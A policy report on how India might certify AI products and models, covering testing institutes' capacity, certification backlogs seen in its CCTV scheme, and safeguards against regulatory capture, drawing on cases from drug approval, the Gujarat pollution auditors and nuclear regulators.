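AISI is the best equipped of the four. Britain's science ministry, DSIT (2026), reports that the institute has more than 100 technical staff, has tested over 30 advanced models and has access agreements with the major frontier developers. According to AISI, its chief technology officer used to lead the governance team at OpenAI, and its interim director came from the intelligence agency GCHQ. DSIT's spending plans (2025) give the institute £60 million a year until 2030 to maintain its current work. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s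 ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million. Spread over four years, that would raise the yearly budget by half.

The American centre is much weaker. Formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, it was recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). If each employee costs $250,000 with overheads, that pays for 40 people and leaves nothing for computing power. In April the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute has been filling in. The centre has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform.

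In October, Reuters relayed a report that three senior officials at the US AI testing centre would move to the White House (*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). Some people think the move could bring the centre more money, while others fear that politicians will influence its findings. A House committee has advanced a bill to establish the centre in law and authorise its funding (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026).

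The EU's AI Office has the strongest legal powers of the four, but it has to buy in part of the expertise it needs to use them. It had about 125 staff in 2025, many of them lawyers and policy officers. That year the European Commission invited bids worth about €9 million for outside help with technical testing.

India's institute lacks the powers and, as far as anyone has disclosed, has few staff. The announcement in IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025) gave no budget or staff numbers. Twenty months later, a Hindustan Times comment article, *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026), was still calling for an institute. India has better access to computing power, because the same announcement offered more than 18,000 AI processors through private cloud companies. These would suit most language tests, but not tests on dangerous material unless the providers could isolate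 the machines.

| Body | Staff | Money | Power over developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Over 100 technical staff | £60 million a year, plus £120 million announced in October 2026 | None, so it relies on agreements |
| US centre (CAISSI) | Small, perhaps a few dozen | $10 million a year | None, so it relies on agreements |
| EU AI Office | About 125 in 2025, not all technical | Part of the Commission's budget | Can demand documents and access, impose fines and restrict models |
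| IndiaAI Safety Institute | Undisclosed | Undisclosed share of the IndiaAI Mission | None |

Pay explains part of the difference. AISI has advertised technical jobs at up to about £145,000 a year, which is high for the British civil service but low for a leading AI company. The American centre and the AI Office must mostly follow federal and EU pay scales. A scientist joining the Indian government at the usual entry grade gets basic pay of 56,100 rupees a month (about 673,000 a year) plus allowances, while an experienced AI engineer in Bengaluru can earn several million rupees a year.

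AISI says it has built "a unique structure within the government" that lets it operate like a start-up. MeitY could do something similar through Digital India Corporation, a non-profit company it controls, which already hires specialists on contract.

### A budget for an Indian unit

Suppose MeitY set up a unit to examine 100 high-risk products and 12 frontier models a year. The salaries, prices and quantities below are assumptions, and the exchange rate used is 90 rupees to the dollar. The $50 for each long run is what GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest successful break-in cost in AISI's hacking test, so failed attempts could well cost more.

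| Item | Assumption | Million rupees a year |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation engineers | 40 at 6 million each | 240 |
| Cybersecurity testers | 15 at 6 million each | 90 |
| Biologists and chemists | 10 at 4 million each | 40 |
| Linguists and social scientists | 16 at 2.5 million each | 40 |
| Lawyers, case managers and security staff | 20 at 2 million each | 40 |
| Doctors and other experts | 200 hours for each of 100 products, at 2,000 rupees an hour | 40 |
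| Running frontier models | 12 models, 2,000 long runs each, $50 a run | 108 |
| Running finished products | 100 products at $5,000 each | 45 |
| Processors for open-weight models | 64 rented all year at 150 rupees an hour | 84 |
| Secure laboratories | Two at 50 million each | 100 |
| New tests from universities and companies | 20 contracts at 10 million each | 200 |
| Administration and surprises | 15% of everything above | 154 |
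| **Total** | | **1,181** |

The total is about 1.2 billion rupees ($13 million), which is more than the American centre gets and less than 6% of what the IndiaAI Mission can spend in an average year. If the engineers and cybersecurity testers cost 15 million rupees each instead of 6 million, the total would rise to about 1.75 billion, which India could still afford.

The unit would have no time to investigate accidents or repeat the yearly tests on products that already had certificates. Its 81 specialists, working 46 weeks a year, would provide about 3,700 person-weeks. If four people spent eight weeks on each product, 100 products would take 3,200 of these. The rest would allow roughly 44 person-weeks for each frontier model, or five people for just under nine weeks.

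The budget is therefore enough only if the law covers few products. China's internet regulator has recently accepted about 800 filings a year. An Indian scheme covering every public chatbot could need eight times as many product tests as this unit can do. MeitY could probably fund that, but hiring 600 specialists would be much harder.

### Why a foreign developer would submit a model

A law could require the American developer to submit its model, but the developer could withhold the model from India instead. That threat is more believable the less India is worth to the company. India has one of the world's largest groups of chatbot users, and a developer that left would lose them to its rivals, but many of them pay nothing. In November 2025 OpenAI began giving Indian users a free year of one of its paid plans, which suggests that it valued future customers there more than immediate revenue.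 A developer might accept an eight-week test to keep those users but refuse to hand over its model's weights.

AISI's experience shows that developers will cooperate with a body that has no power over them if they get something in return. AISI gives them skilled testers who find faults before criminals do, and sometimes knowledge that only a government has. A new Indian unit could not match AISI's hacking skills, but it could offer tests in Indian languages, graded by Indian doctors, which many developers would struggle to arrange themselves.

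Business customers could also put pressure on the developer. If hospitals could buy only certified assistants, the Pune company would have to choose a model whose developer had given STQC what it needed. Once one American developer had done so, the others would lose business by refusing. STQC would still have to convince developers that it could keep what they shared secret, and one leak of a model without safeguards could end the cooperation.

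MeitY would have the least leverage over developers of the most capable models. If a developer withheld one from India, Indian companies would have to use a worse one, and CERT-In might lose a tool for finding flaws in Indian software. A small unit should probably begin with finished products, where it has something to offer applicants, who are usually in India. For the underlying models, it could seek agreements like AISI's.

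India has already made foreign companies submit technology to government laboratories, in a market where it had a stronger hand.

### Testing every connected camera

In 2021 India's junior IT minister told Parliament that government institutions had a million cameras from Chinese companies, and that video sent to servers abroad was vulnerable. In June 2024 the government began requiring tests for the cameras it bought. From 9 April 2025 the requirement covered every internet-connected surveillance camera made in India or imported. This gave STQC, which runs the scheme, control over access to a large consumer market.

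The fullest account is Reuters' *India makes software, hardware testing mandatory for CCTVs amid Chinese spying concerns* (2025), which draws on official minutes and company emails. Six days before the deadline, officials met 17 Indian and foreign manufacturers. Many said they weren't ready and asked for more time, but the officials refused, saying the policy "addresses a genuine security issue".

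A camera must have a tamper-proof case, encryption and strong malware detection. Industry executives told Reuters that the manufacturer runs software tools on its source code and gives the reports to the laboratory. If the camera uses a proprietary communication protocol instead of a standard one such as Wi-Fi, the laboratory may ask for the code itself. Officials may also inspect factories abroad.

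The trade article *India tightens rules on security cameras* describes 30 checks followed by a factory visit, in which inspectors follow production from incoming parts to the finished camera. Companies such as CP Plus, India's largest camera maker, hoped the visits would expose sellers who put their own label on imported cameras. One application can cover up to ten models if they share the same sensors, chips and software. The manufacturer must also apply separately for a safety test in another laboratory.

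On 28 May 2025, seven weeks after the deadline, Reuters counted 342 pending applications. STQC's 15 laboratories could work on 28 at a time. They had finished testing 35 of the 342, and only one of those came from a foreign company. STQC's capacity figures disappeared from its website after Reuters asked about them.

Some of the delay came from the applicants. Bosch and the Taiwanese company Vivotek had submitted cameras and were waiting, but Xiaomi's application had stalled because officials wanted more registration details for two factories in China that made its cameras. Xiaomi wrote that the laboratory had told it this requirement applied to applications from countries that share a land border with India, although the published rule has no such clause.

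In December 2025, STQC (2025) complained about applicants who completed one test scheme before applying for the second, apparently to delay or avoid its stricter checks. The second examination then raised doubts about the first, and laboratories had to redo work. A single application for both schemes might have prevented this.

MeitY had let sellers clear their old stock, but it withdrew that permission in a memorandum of 16 January 2026, according to *STQC ER*, a guide to the rules by the Indian camera maker Matrix. Since 1 April 2026, nobody may sell a connected camera that does not meet the requirements. There seems to be no public count of the backlog for 2026. Withdrawing the permission suggests that MeitY thought enough certified cameras were available, but it may instead have lost patience with the manufacturers.

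### Who gained and who lost

Installers, many of them small Indian businesses, suffered first. In *Regulatory bottleneck under India’s STQC mandate leaves security integrators scrambling*, Antony Kavin Bosco describes equipping 120 branches of a financial company. The cameras ran out after 70 or 80. His client paid about 2,000 rupees for each, but he was buying them for 3,600 because distributors with old stock had raised their prices. A shopkeeper in New Delhi told Reuters that his revenue had halved in a month.

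Some buyers went back to analogue cameras, which the rule does not cover. Others switched from global brands to Indian ones because the Indian ones were available. AI users could also switch products, and much faster. If the Pune company's assistant were waiting for certification, patients would ask about their symptoms on a general chatbot that nobody had tested for medical advice.

Krishnan (2026), in *Blocking with One Hand, Incentivizing with the Other*, puts Indian manufacturers' share of the market at 80% as of 2025, but the rule can't explain all of that. Krishnan describes how Indian companies spent five years adapting the cameras' software and replacing Chinese chips with Taiwanese ones. Government tenders favoured Indian suppliers, and suspicion of Chinese cameras grew after a border clash in 2020. According to the market research firm Counterpoint, CP Plus already had 48% of the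 market by May 2025, when hardly any companies had a certificate.

The rule probably added to a trend that had already begun by keeping competitors out for months. Chinese suppliers also faced other pressure in 2026. Delhi began replacing nearly 140,000 Hikvision cameras that April, according to Electronics For You's *India’s Security-First Rules Reset Surveillance Systems Risk*, although the new rules did not apply to cameras already installed.

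Krishnan thinks Indian companies could replace foreign ones partly because cameras are fairly simple, buyers don't care much about brands and switching is easy. Switching between AI models can be easy too, but no Indian company makes one as capable as the best American models. If India kept those models out, Indian developers could not fill the gap for years.

### How a queue gets out of hand

STQC first expected each camera application to take two months, according to the article on CP Plus. If a test takes eight weeks and there are 28 places, the laboratories finish 3.5 applications a week. At that rate, the last of the 342 applications would be finished after about 98 weeks, or 88 weeks if the 35 already tested need no more laboratory time.

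That assumes nobody else applies. Manufacturers had filed 142 of the applications in the seven weeks since the deadline, or about 20 a week, nearly six times as fast as the laboratories could finish them. Much of this was surely a temporary rush. But even with only three new applications a week, the queue would shrink by one every two weeks and take 13 years to clear.

To clear the backlog in six months while three new applications arrive each week, STQC would have to finish about 16 applications a week, which requires 129 testing places. Cutting the test from eight weeks to four would increase capacity as much as doubling the number of laboratories. A ministry planning to certify AI should therefore start with one small group of products and add others only when the queue is short.

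AI developers would keep releasing models during those 98 weeks. The testing firm Artificial Analysis reported in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (November 2026) that Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November 2026, its fourth model in seven weeks. At that pace, it would release 56 models while the last applicant waited. Even with no queue, several newer models would come out during an eight-week test.

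The Pune company doesn't need every new model and could keep using a certified one for a year. But developers retire old models, and newer ones often make fewer medical mistakes, so the company might have to apply for its next certificate on the day it receives the current one.

### Approving a bad product and delaying a good one

A certifier can approve a product that hurts people, or hold back one that would have helped them. The first mistake is much easier to see. If a certified assistant tells a man with a heart attack to wait until morning, his family may sue and a minister may have to answer in Parliament. Nobody knows that he could have been saved if the assistant that would have sent him to hospital is still awaiting certification. Officials therefore have a reason to certify slowly even when faster certification would save more lives.

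Drug approval provides evidence of both mistakes. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, an examiner at the FDA, refused to approve the sedative thalidomide without better evidence from its maker. Other countries allowed it, and more than 10,000 children were born with severe malformations, few of them American.

By the 1980s, patients with AIDS were protesting that the same caution was killing them. A 1992 law let the FDA charge drug companies fees, hire more reviewers and commit to target review times. The economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the faster approvals had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that at most 56,000 had been lost to drugs that the FDA approved in those years and later withdrew. The estimate supports faster review, but much of that speed came from extra staff. A ministry that set a deadline without hiring more reviewers might not get the same result.

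European medical device regulation shows how correcting lax certification can cause delays. A French company, Poly Implant Prothèse, filled breast implants with industrial silicone while a notified body was certifying its quality system. After the scandal, the EU passed stricter rules, which took effect in 2021 and required notified bodies to qualify again. Many did not. By October 2022, manufacturers had filed more than 8,000 applications under the new rules, and notified bodies had issued fewer than 2,000 certificates. Heart specialists warned that companies were dropping devices for children because they sold too few to recover the cost of certification. In 2023 the EU postponed the deadlines to 2027 and 2028, which left older devices on sale under certificates it had considered too weak.

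For health assistants, one can roughly estimate how long a delay is worthwhile. Suppose one application in ten is for a dangerous product that would kill five people a week for 20 weeks before anyone stopped it. The other nine would each save one life a week. A test that catches every dangerous product saves an average of 0.1 × 5 × 20 = 10 lives per application, but each week of delay means 0.9 fewer lives saved. An eight-week test is worthwhile because the delay loses 7.2 lives, whereas a 98-week wait loses 88. The break-even point is about 11 weeks.

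All these numbers are invented. A test that missed half the dangerous products would justify only five or six weeks of delay. A much longer delay could be justified for a model that might help someone start an epidemic, because the possible harm is so large, but only if the test could detect the danger. A single time limit for every AI product would therefore make little sense.

### Ways to shorten the wait

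When camera makers complained, MeitY said it might accredit more laboratories. For AI, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) proposes a body that would accredit and fund independent evaluators. More laboratories help if equipment or office space is scarce, but if the shortage is of skilled people, new laboratories mostly hire them away from the old ones. Laboratories may also apply the same standard differently, so STQC staff would have to spend time checking their work.

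Companies can supply parts of the test without making the certification decision. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale AI, which sells training data to AI developers, has published a test of chemistry risks to help American agencies assess models. STQC could use such tests immediately, but it would depend on a supplier that sells to developers, and it would still need new questions of its own.

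A legal deadline forces the certifier to plan, but reviewers may rush as it approaches. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved just before the FDA's deadlines were more likely than others to have safety problems later, though FDA staff disputed the data. If a missed deadline means automatic approval, a flood of applications could put untested products on sale. If the developer just gets a refund of its fee, the public stays protected but the queue remains. For a health assistant, automatic permission for a small trial might be a fair compromise.

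Provisional approval lets people use a product while tests continue. The FDA has allowed this for drugs for serious diseases since 1992, on condition that the maker completes further trials. In 2011 it provisionally approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth. A large trial found in 2019 that the drug did not work, yet it stayed on the market until 2023. MeitY could withdraw an assistant much faster, since the company can turn it off. To prevent a similar delay, a provisional certificate should expire on a fixed date unless the assistant has passed the remaining tests. The first patients would still bear more risk than later ones, and this approach would not work for open-weight models.

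India could also accept tests done abroad. If AISI had already spent weeks trying to make a model help with cyberattacks, STQC would gain little by repeating the work with fewer experts. But AISI does not issue certificates, so STQC would have to decide what AISI's findings meant. It would also need the developer's permission to see unpublished results. Tests done in London are unlikely to cover caste or Tamil written in Roman script, so India would have to add those itself.

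Relying on one foreign body would be risky. An Indian scheme that depended on the American centre's published reports would have had no new ones to use after the centre stopped publishing them in 2026. STQC could accept results from several institutes and repeat a few of the tests itself. Repeating them would take some staff away from product tests, but those staff would keep the skills India would need if a foreign institute closed or changed its policy.

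Lighter retesting would probably save the most time for products that already have a certificate. The Chinese camera maker Infinova complained to MeitY about having to retest its cameras after software upgrades. A company in that position may delay a security fix to avoid the queue, so a strict retesting rule can leave customers with a less secure camera. Under the change plan described earlier, the Pune company would run a fixed set of tests itself and release small updates the same day. STQC would have to trust the company's results, and might discover a bad update only when it next checked the live service.

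## Conflicts of interest and regulatory capture

A certifier with enough staff and no queue can still reach the wrong decision if it prefers a particular result. MeitY would often have a preference because it promotes the AI industry, pays for Indian models, uses AI in its own services and writes rules on what people may post online. If it also certified AI systems, it would decide which ones the public may have.

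### Five roles in one ministry

The most visible conflict is financial. In July 2026 Vaishnaw told Parliament that the IndiaAI Mission had selected 20 proposals for Indian models, 12 for large language models and eight for small ones (ANI, *IndiaAI Mission*, 2026). They include two large models from the start-up Sarvam AI, a speech model from Gnani.ai and multilingual models from BharatGen, a consortium led by IIT Bombay. The Mission had also approved 9.3 million hours of processor time for 237 projects. At 150 rupees an hour, that time is worth about 1.4 billion rupees, more than the hypothetical Indian testing unit would cost in a year.

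Suppose the Pune company's assistant and a rival's both recognise 98.7% of emergencies, just short of a 99% pass mark. The Pune company rents an American model, and the rival uses one of Sarvam's. If STQC refuses the rival, somebody in the ministry has to explain why it paid for a model that it now keeps out of hospitals, whereas refusing the Pune company requires no such explanation. Officials would have to decide which disputed cases to count, whether to allow a retest and whether a conditional certificate would do, and they could honestly resolve each doubt in favour of the product they hoped would succeed.

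ISO's ban on certifying one's own products may not apply to a ministry that only paid for part of a product, but the ministry would have much the same temptation to certify it.

Every pair of the ministry's roles puts some decision at risk:

| Roles | Decision at risk | Who would gain |
|---|---|---|
| Promoter and certifier | How strict and how long the tests are | AI companies in general |
| Funder and certifier | Whether a funded model passes, and whether its rivals do | Funded Indian firms and the officials who chose them |
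| Buyer and certifier | Whether to suspend a system that the ministry itself relies on | The supplier and the ministry |
| Content regulator and certifier | Which political answers count as unsafe | The party in power |
| Promoter and funder | Which proposals get computing time | Firms that make good announcements |
| Promoter and buyer | Whether a public service needs AI at all | Sellers of AI |
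| Promoter and content regulator | How much policing of deepfakes to demand | Platforms that the ministry wants to attract |
| Funder and buyer | Who wins a government contract | Funded firms |
| Funder and content regulator | Whether a company keeps its computing time after an embarrassing answer | Ministers |
| Buyer and content regulator | What a government chatbot tells people about the government's failures | Ministers |

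MeitY already has the last six of these conflicts, so it would keep them even if another body issued the certificates. Issuing certificates itself would make the conflicts more serious, because MeitY could then keep a product off the market.

Favouritism towards Indian firms would be harder to spot than a lenient pass, because the written rules could be the same for everyone. The head of Gnani.ai reasonably asked in October for foreign models to face the same rules as Indian ones. But the Mission supports his company, so MeitY would be setting the terms on which a company it funds competes. A duty to hand over model weights, for example, would make little difference to Sarvam if it publishes its weights anyway, but might drive an American developer away. The ministry's camera scheme shows that security and industrial policy can be hard to separate. Krishnan compares the scheme with China's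 Great Firewall, which restricted information and Western companies and also gave Chinese internet platforms room to grow.

Political pressure might never appear in writing, unlike the March 2024 permission rule, which people could read and criticize. India could discourage criticism of the government without a question bank like China's. If a chatbot embarrassed a minister, an official could ask for another round of tests before renewing its certificate. Developers would soon learn to train their models to avoid Indian politics, and there would be no refusal for a court to review.

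### Capture, corruption and orders from above

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* that industries often want regulation because the state can give them things they cannot get for themselves, such as subsidies, fixed prices and barriers to new competitors. One of his tests used the weight limits that American states set for lorries in the early 1930s. Limits tended to be higher in states where farmers owned many lorries, and in states where railways carried freight over long distances and so faced less competition from road transport.

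Stigler's explanation of regulatory capture starts from who has a reason to pay attention. Suppose a rule that keeps out foreign chatbots earns five Indian companies 200 million rupees each a year and costs 500 million users 2 rupees each. Gains and losses both total 1 billion rupees. Each company has good reason to pay for lawyers and lobbyists to defend the rule, but a user has little reason to write even a letter over 2 rupees. In 1976 the economist Sam Peltzman added that politicians also need the losers' votes, so an industry rarely gets everything it wants.

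Later work looked at how agencies come to share an industry's views. An agency often depends on companies to explain their own technology. Few people outside the frontier developers know how a large model behaves during training, so MeitY would have to ask those developers what a reasonable test would be. Officials may also adopt the outlook of the people they meet every week, which the legal scholar James Kwak has called "cultural capture".

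The prospect of a later job in industry can also create a conflict of interest. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann reported in 2018 that US patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them, and were also lenient towards other firms that might have hired them. An AI examiner does similar work and probably has better job prospects. If developers pay two or three times as much as the government, an examiner may hesitate to antagonize them even if none ever offers a job.

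Regulatory capture is easy to allege, but Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss argued in 2014 that an accuser should show both that a policy departs from the public interest and that industry pressure caused it. A lenient decision on the rival's assistant would prove neither, since the panel might sincerely believe that patients would be worse off without the assistant.

Regulatory capture can happen without anyone breaking the law, as when an examiner passes an AI assistant because every expert she consulted works for an AI company. Corruption, such as taking cash to pass the assistant, is a crime, and the police can look for the money. Political direction comes from ministers and can hurt the industry, as the 2024 advisory did. The remedies for capture and political direction can conflict, because keeping ministers away from a certifier protects it from political orders but may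 leave it with nobody but the industry to talk to.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to keep examiners honest comes from an experiment in India. Since 1996, highly polluting factories in Gujarat have had to submit a yearly audit to the state's pollution regulator, and each factory chooses and pays its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement (*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

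The old system had formal safeguards. Auditors had to renew their approval every two years, could not audit a factory more than three years in a row and could lose their approval for false reports. Yet factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while an audit with all the samples taken would have cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant. Some auditors were evidently writing down readings without measuring anything.

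The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers assigned about half to a new system for two years and left the others under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, 45,000 rupees in the first year.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
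- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

To compare the systems, the researchers also had the colleges repeat readings at some factories under the old system, where 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to do this. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come from choosing better firms.

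About six months after the last audits, factories in the new system were also polluting less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Nearly all of the improvement came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues link this to how the regulator punished offenders. When it acted on readings above ten times the limit, it cut off utilities or threatened closure more than 70% of the time, compared with less than 10% for readings under one and a half times the limit. Honest reports therefore reduced pollution mainly where the regulator was prepared to act on them.

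The researchers introduced the four parts as one package, so they can't tell how much each contributed, but reported readings jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus mattered. The experiment lasted only two years. With more time, the people repeating the readings might have begun colluding with the auditors.

Much of this also applies to private certifiers of AI. MeitY or another body could assign them at random, pay them from a fund and have someone else repeat a fifth of their tests. Repeating a test is in one way easier for software, because a laboratory can run the same version of a chatbot on the same cases, whereas a factory's smoke changes from day to day. The chatbot's answers may still vary because of randomness in the model. If a certifier wrongly passed five products a year, there would be a 67% chance of repeating the test on at least one of them within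 a year, and an 89% chance within two years.

Very low prices would also be evidence that a certifier is skipping required work. If doctors must spend 200 hours reading a chatbot's answers at 2,000 rupees an hour, that work alone costs 400,000 rupees, so a certifier that charges 100,000 rupees for the whole job is almost certainly not doing all of it.

India may have too few certifiers to assign them to developers by lottery. Gujarat had 42 audit firms active in the first year of its experiment with random assignment. With only two certifiers, a developer would have an even chance of getting the one it preferred, and could build close relationships with both. Random assignment would also do little for frontier models, because an auditor could need months to learn enough about a developer's internal systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where starting with a new client takes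 an auditor a lot of work.

The repeat checks also need a question that assessors can agree on. Doctors can agree that a patient with crushing chest pain should go to hospital, but two teams can disagree in good faith about how much a model would help somebody make a biological weapon. A bonus for matching the second team's answer might therefore reward caution or imitation.

A larger difference is that the regulator in Gujarat wanted the truth. It did not own the factories, and it helped design the experiment. The reforms tested there addressed the auditor's interest in pleasing the factory, but they would not stop a ministry from ignoring an honest report about a model it had paid for.

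### Driving licences in Delhi

A government office can also issue certificates that are weak evidence of safety. For *Does Corruption Produce Unsafe Drivers?* (2006), Bertrand, Djankov and colleagues followed 822 people applying for a driving licence in New Delhi. They randomly offered some applicants a bonus for getting a licence quickly, gave others free driving lessons and left the rest as a comparison group. Afterwards the researchers tested the applicants' driving themselves, without warning.

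According to the World Bank's summary of the study, people in the bonus group got their licences 40% faster and at a 20% higher rate. Learning to drive does not explain this, since 69% of the group failed the researchers' test. The bonus helped people get a licence much more than free lessons did.

Bertrand and colleagues found that officials failed applicants at a high rate whether or not they could drive. Applicants responded by paying private "agents", who bribed officials to let applicants skip the test. Agents quoted about the same price to everyone the researchers sent to ask, regardless of their driving skills. *Obtaining a Driver's License in India*, the version published in 2007, reports that every extralegal payment went through an agent.

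An official who can fail any applicant without a clear reason can sell approval. If STQC could reject an assistant as "unreliable" without publishing scores, companies would look for a consultant who knew the right person, and a long wait would make that consultant more valuable. A start-up with four months of money left has the same reason to pay for a faster decision as an applicant with a bonus to collect. If honest companies fail as often as careless ones, better engineering brings them little benefit, just as driving lessons brought applicants little benefit.

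The comparison with Delhi is limited because its licensing offices dealt with many people whose driving left no record, whereas an AI certifier might handle 100 products a year and keep every answer. An outside laboratory could then discover that a test never took place. Large developers also have lawyers and access to ministers, so small bribes are less likely and lobbying is more likely. Bertrand and colleagues showed how a test can become worthless, but they did not try out a reform of the licensing office. Gujarat offers better evidence on remedies, though only for private examiners.

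### Regulators that share a home with their industry

The US Atomic Energy Commission, which Congress created in 1946, both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. By the early 1970s critics were accusing it of playing down its own experts' doubts, for example about whether emergency cooling systems would work. In 1974 Congress voted to abolish it. A new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over safety, and another agency took over research and promotion.

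The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission was created without a legal duty to promote nuclear power, but it inherited much of its staff from the Atomic Energy Commission, which had held that duty. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential inquiry found that some of the old promotional attitude still influenced how the new agency worked. Later critics have instead accused the agency of excessive caution. It approved no new reactors for construction between the late 1970s and 2012, though high costs and weak demand explain much of that gap.

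A regulator can depend on an industry even when it has no duty to promote that industry. Congress ended the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) duty to promote aviation in 1996, but the FAA lacked the staff to examine every part of a new airliner, so it authorised some Boeing employees to check the company's work on its behalf. Boeing added software to the 737 MAX that could push the nose down when a single sensor indicated the plane was climbing too steeply. Faulty readings contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people.

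Congressional investigators reported in 2020 that Boeing had withheld important information about the software and that the FAA had failed to oversee the company properly. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had misled the FAA. The Boeing employees with delegated powers knew the aircraft better than any official, but they worked for the company whose schedule depended on their approval. In an internal Boeing survey from 2016, 39% of them said they had felt undue pressure. An Indian certifier would face the same problem if it let the Pune company test its own updates and never repeated the tests.

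India's nuclear regulator is the closest comparison to a certifier inside MeitY. The government set up the Atomic Energy Regulatory Board (AERB) by executive order in 1983. The board reported to the Atomic Energy Commission, whose chair also heads the department that runs India's nuclear programme. The Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), India's national auditor, found in *Activities of Atomic Energy Regulatory Board* (2012) that the board was still legally subordinate to the central government. The CAG wanted a regulator created by law, with power to make final decisions and set standards.

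The board denied that this affected its work. It told a parliamentary committee that it was "fully autonomous with regard to its regulatory decision making", according to Business Standard's *PAC N-regulator responds to CAG report on its performance*. Its individual decisions may well have been independent, but outsiders can't tell whether a regulator that rarely clashes with its parent department is independent or has learned which disputes to avoid.

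India's parliament finally gave the Atomic Energy Regulatory Board a basis in law in December 2025, through the SHANTI Act, which also opened nuclear power to private companies. *The Sustainable Harnessing and Advancement of Nuclear Energy for Transforming India Bill* (Toppo, 2025) describes the new arrangement. The central government appoints the board's members for three years and may extend their terms by up to three more years. The Atomic Energy Commission sets up the committee that recommends them. The Commission's chair also leads the council that hears appeals against the board's decisions, and the board's own chair sits on that council. A further appeal goes to the Appellate Tribunal for Electricity, which is more clearly independent.

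The Department of Atomic Energy, which promotes nuclear power in India, is also drafting the rules for licensing the industry under the SHANTI Act. In July 2026 the government told Parliament that it had granted no private licences because it was still drafting the rules (webindia123, *Govt informs Parliament no private nuclear licences granted*, 2026). The department published drafts the next month and took comments until 4 September (World Nuclear News, *India begins public consultation on SHANTI Bill rules*, 2026). Accounts differ on whether the Act is in force. Norton Rose Fulbright's *SHANTI Act* dates it from 21 December 2025, while Nuclear Engineering International's *India passes SHANTI nuclear bill* reports that it takes effect only once the government announces a date.

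Those drafts also say that imported technology must not adversely affect "the interest of India". A similar phrase in an AI law could cover a hidden backdoor in a foreign model or, just as easily, lost sales for Sarvam.

The board has depended heavily on the Department of Atomic Energy for staff. Deccan Herald's *Can AERB power India's nuclear ambition* argues that the board, now independent by law, has to show that it is independent in practice. The physicist M. V. Ramana is more doubtful, and in Down To Earth's *Atomic juncture* he sees an "inherent conflict of interest" unless the government substantially strengthens the board's independence.

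### Which safeguards would help

A law could create an AI certifier outside the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), but the history of the Atomic Energy Regulatory Board shows that legal status is not enough to make a regulator independent. If MeitY chose the new body's members, supplied its staff and set its budget each year, the body would have strong reasons to please the ministry. India's Data Protection Board has some of these weaknesses, since the central government appoints its members to two-year terms and may reappoint them. A single six-year term would be better, because members could refuse to certify a government-funded model without worrying about reappointment.

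Parliament could give the opposition a say in appointments to the AI certifier. The committee that recommends India's information commissioners consists of the prime minister, another minister and the leader of the opposition in the lower house. The two ministers can outvote the opposition leader, who can still object publicly. For the AI certifier, Parliament could require all three to agree, but posts might stay empty if they disagreed.

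Good evidence from Gujarat supports assigning auditors at random and paying them from a common fund, but only as part of a package that includes repeat checks of their work. Duflo and colleagues warn that higher pay can achieve little without checks, since an auditor might keep the extra money or pass some of it back to the client. India should adopt all three measures for AI, and should expect much less from the first two without repeat checks.

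Whoever repeats the tests must also be independent. For repeat tests, Gujarat used engineering colleges that never audited the factories in the experiment. India's leading technical institutes have the skills to check AI tests, but some also build models with the ministry's money, as IIT Bombay does through BharatGen. Such an institute could check hospital booking software, for example, but should not check chatbots that compete with its own.

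The certifier should publish the results of repeat tests without needing a minister's approval. Otherwise MeitY could learn that a certifier had wrongly passed a product built on a funded model and quietly do nothing. Published scores and reasons would also make it harder to fail good applicants arbitrarily, as officials did in Delhi. They would help less against political pressure through delay, so the certifier should also have to explain any decision that takes much longer than usual.

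Limits on later employment would deal with the temptation that Tabakovic and Wollmann found among patent examiners. Senior Indian civil servants already need permission to take a commercial job within a year of retiring. That rule would not cover most AI examiners, who would be engineers in their thirties on short contracts. A ban of several years would deter the people the certifier most needs. It seems more realistic to bar examiners for six months, on full pay, from joining any company whose product they had judged. If ten engineers left each year, each earning 6 million rupees a year, this would cost 30 million rupees, or about 2.5% of the hypothetical unit's budget.

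The SHANTI Act's appeal council lets a regulator's chair help judge complaints about the regulator. An AI tribunal should avoid this by having no members from MeitY or the certifier. Most appeals would come from companies that were refused certification, so the tribunal could correct unfair refusals but would catch few lenient passes unless patients' groups could appeal too. Even a good tribunal would be slow, and a start-up might run out of money before winning its appeal.

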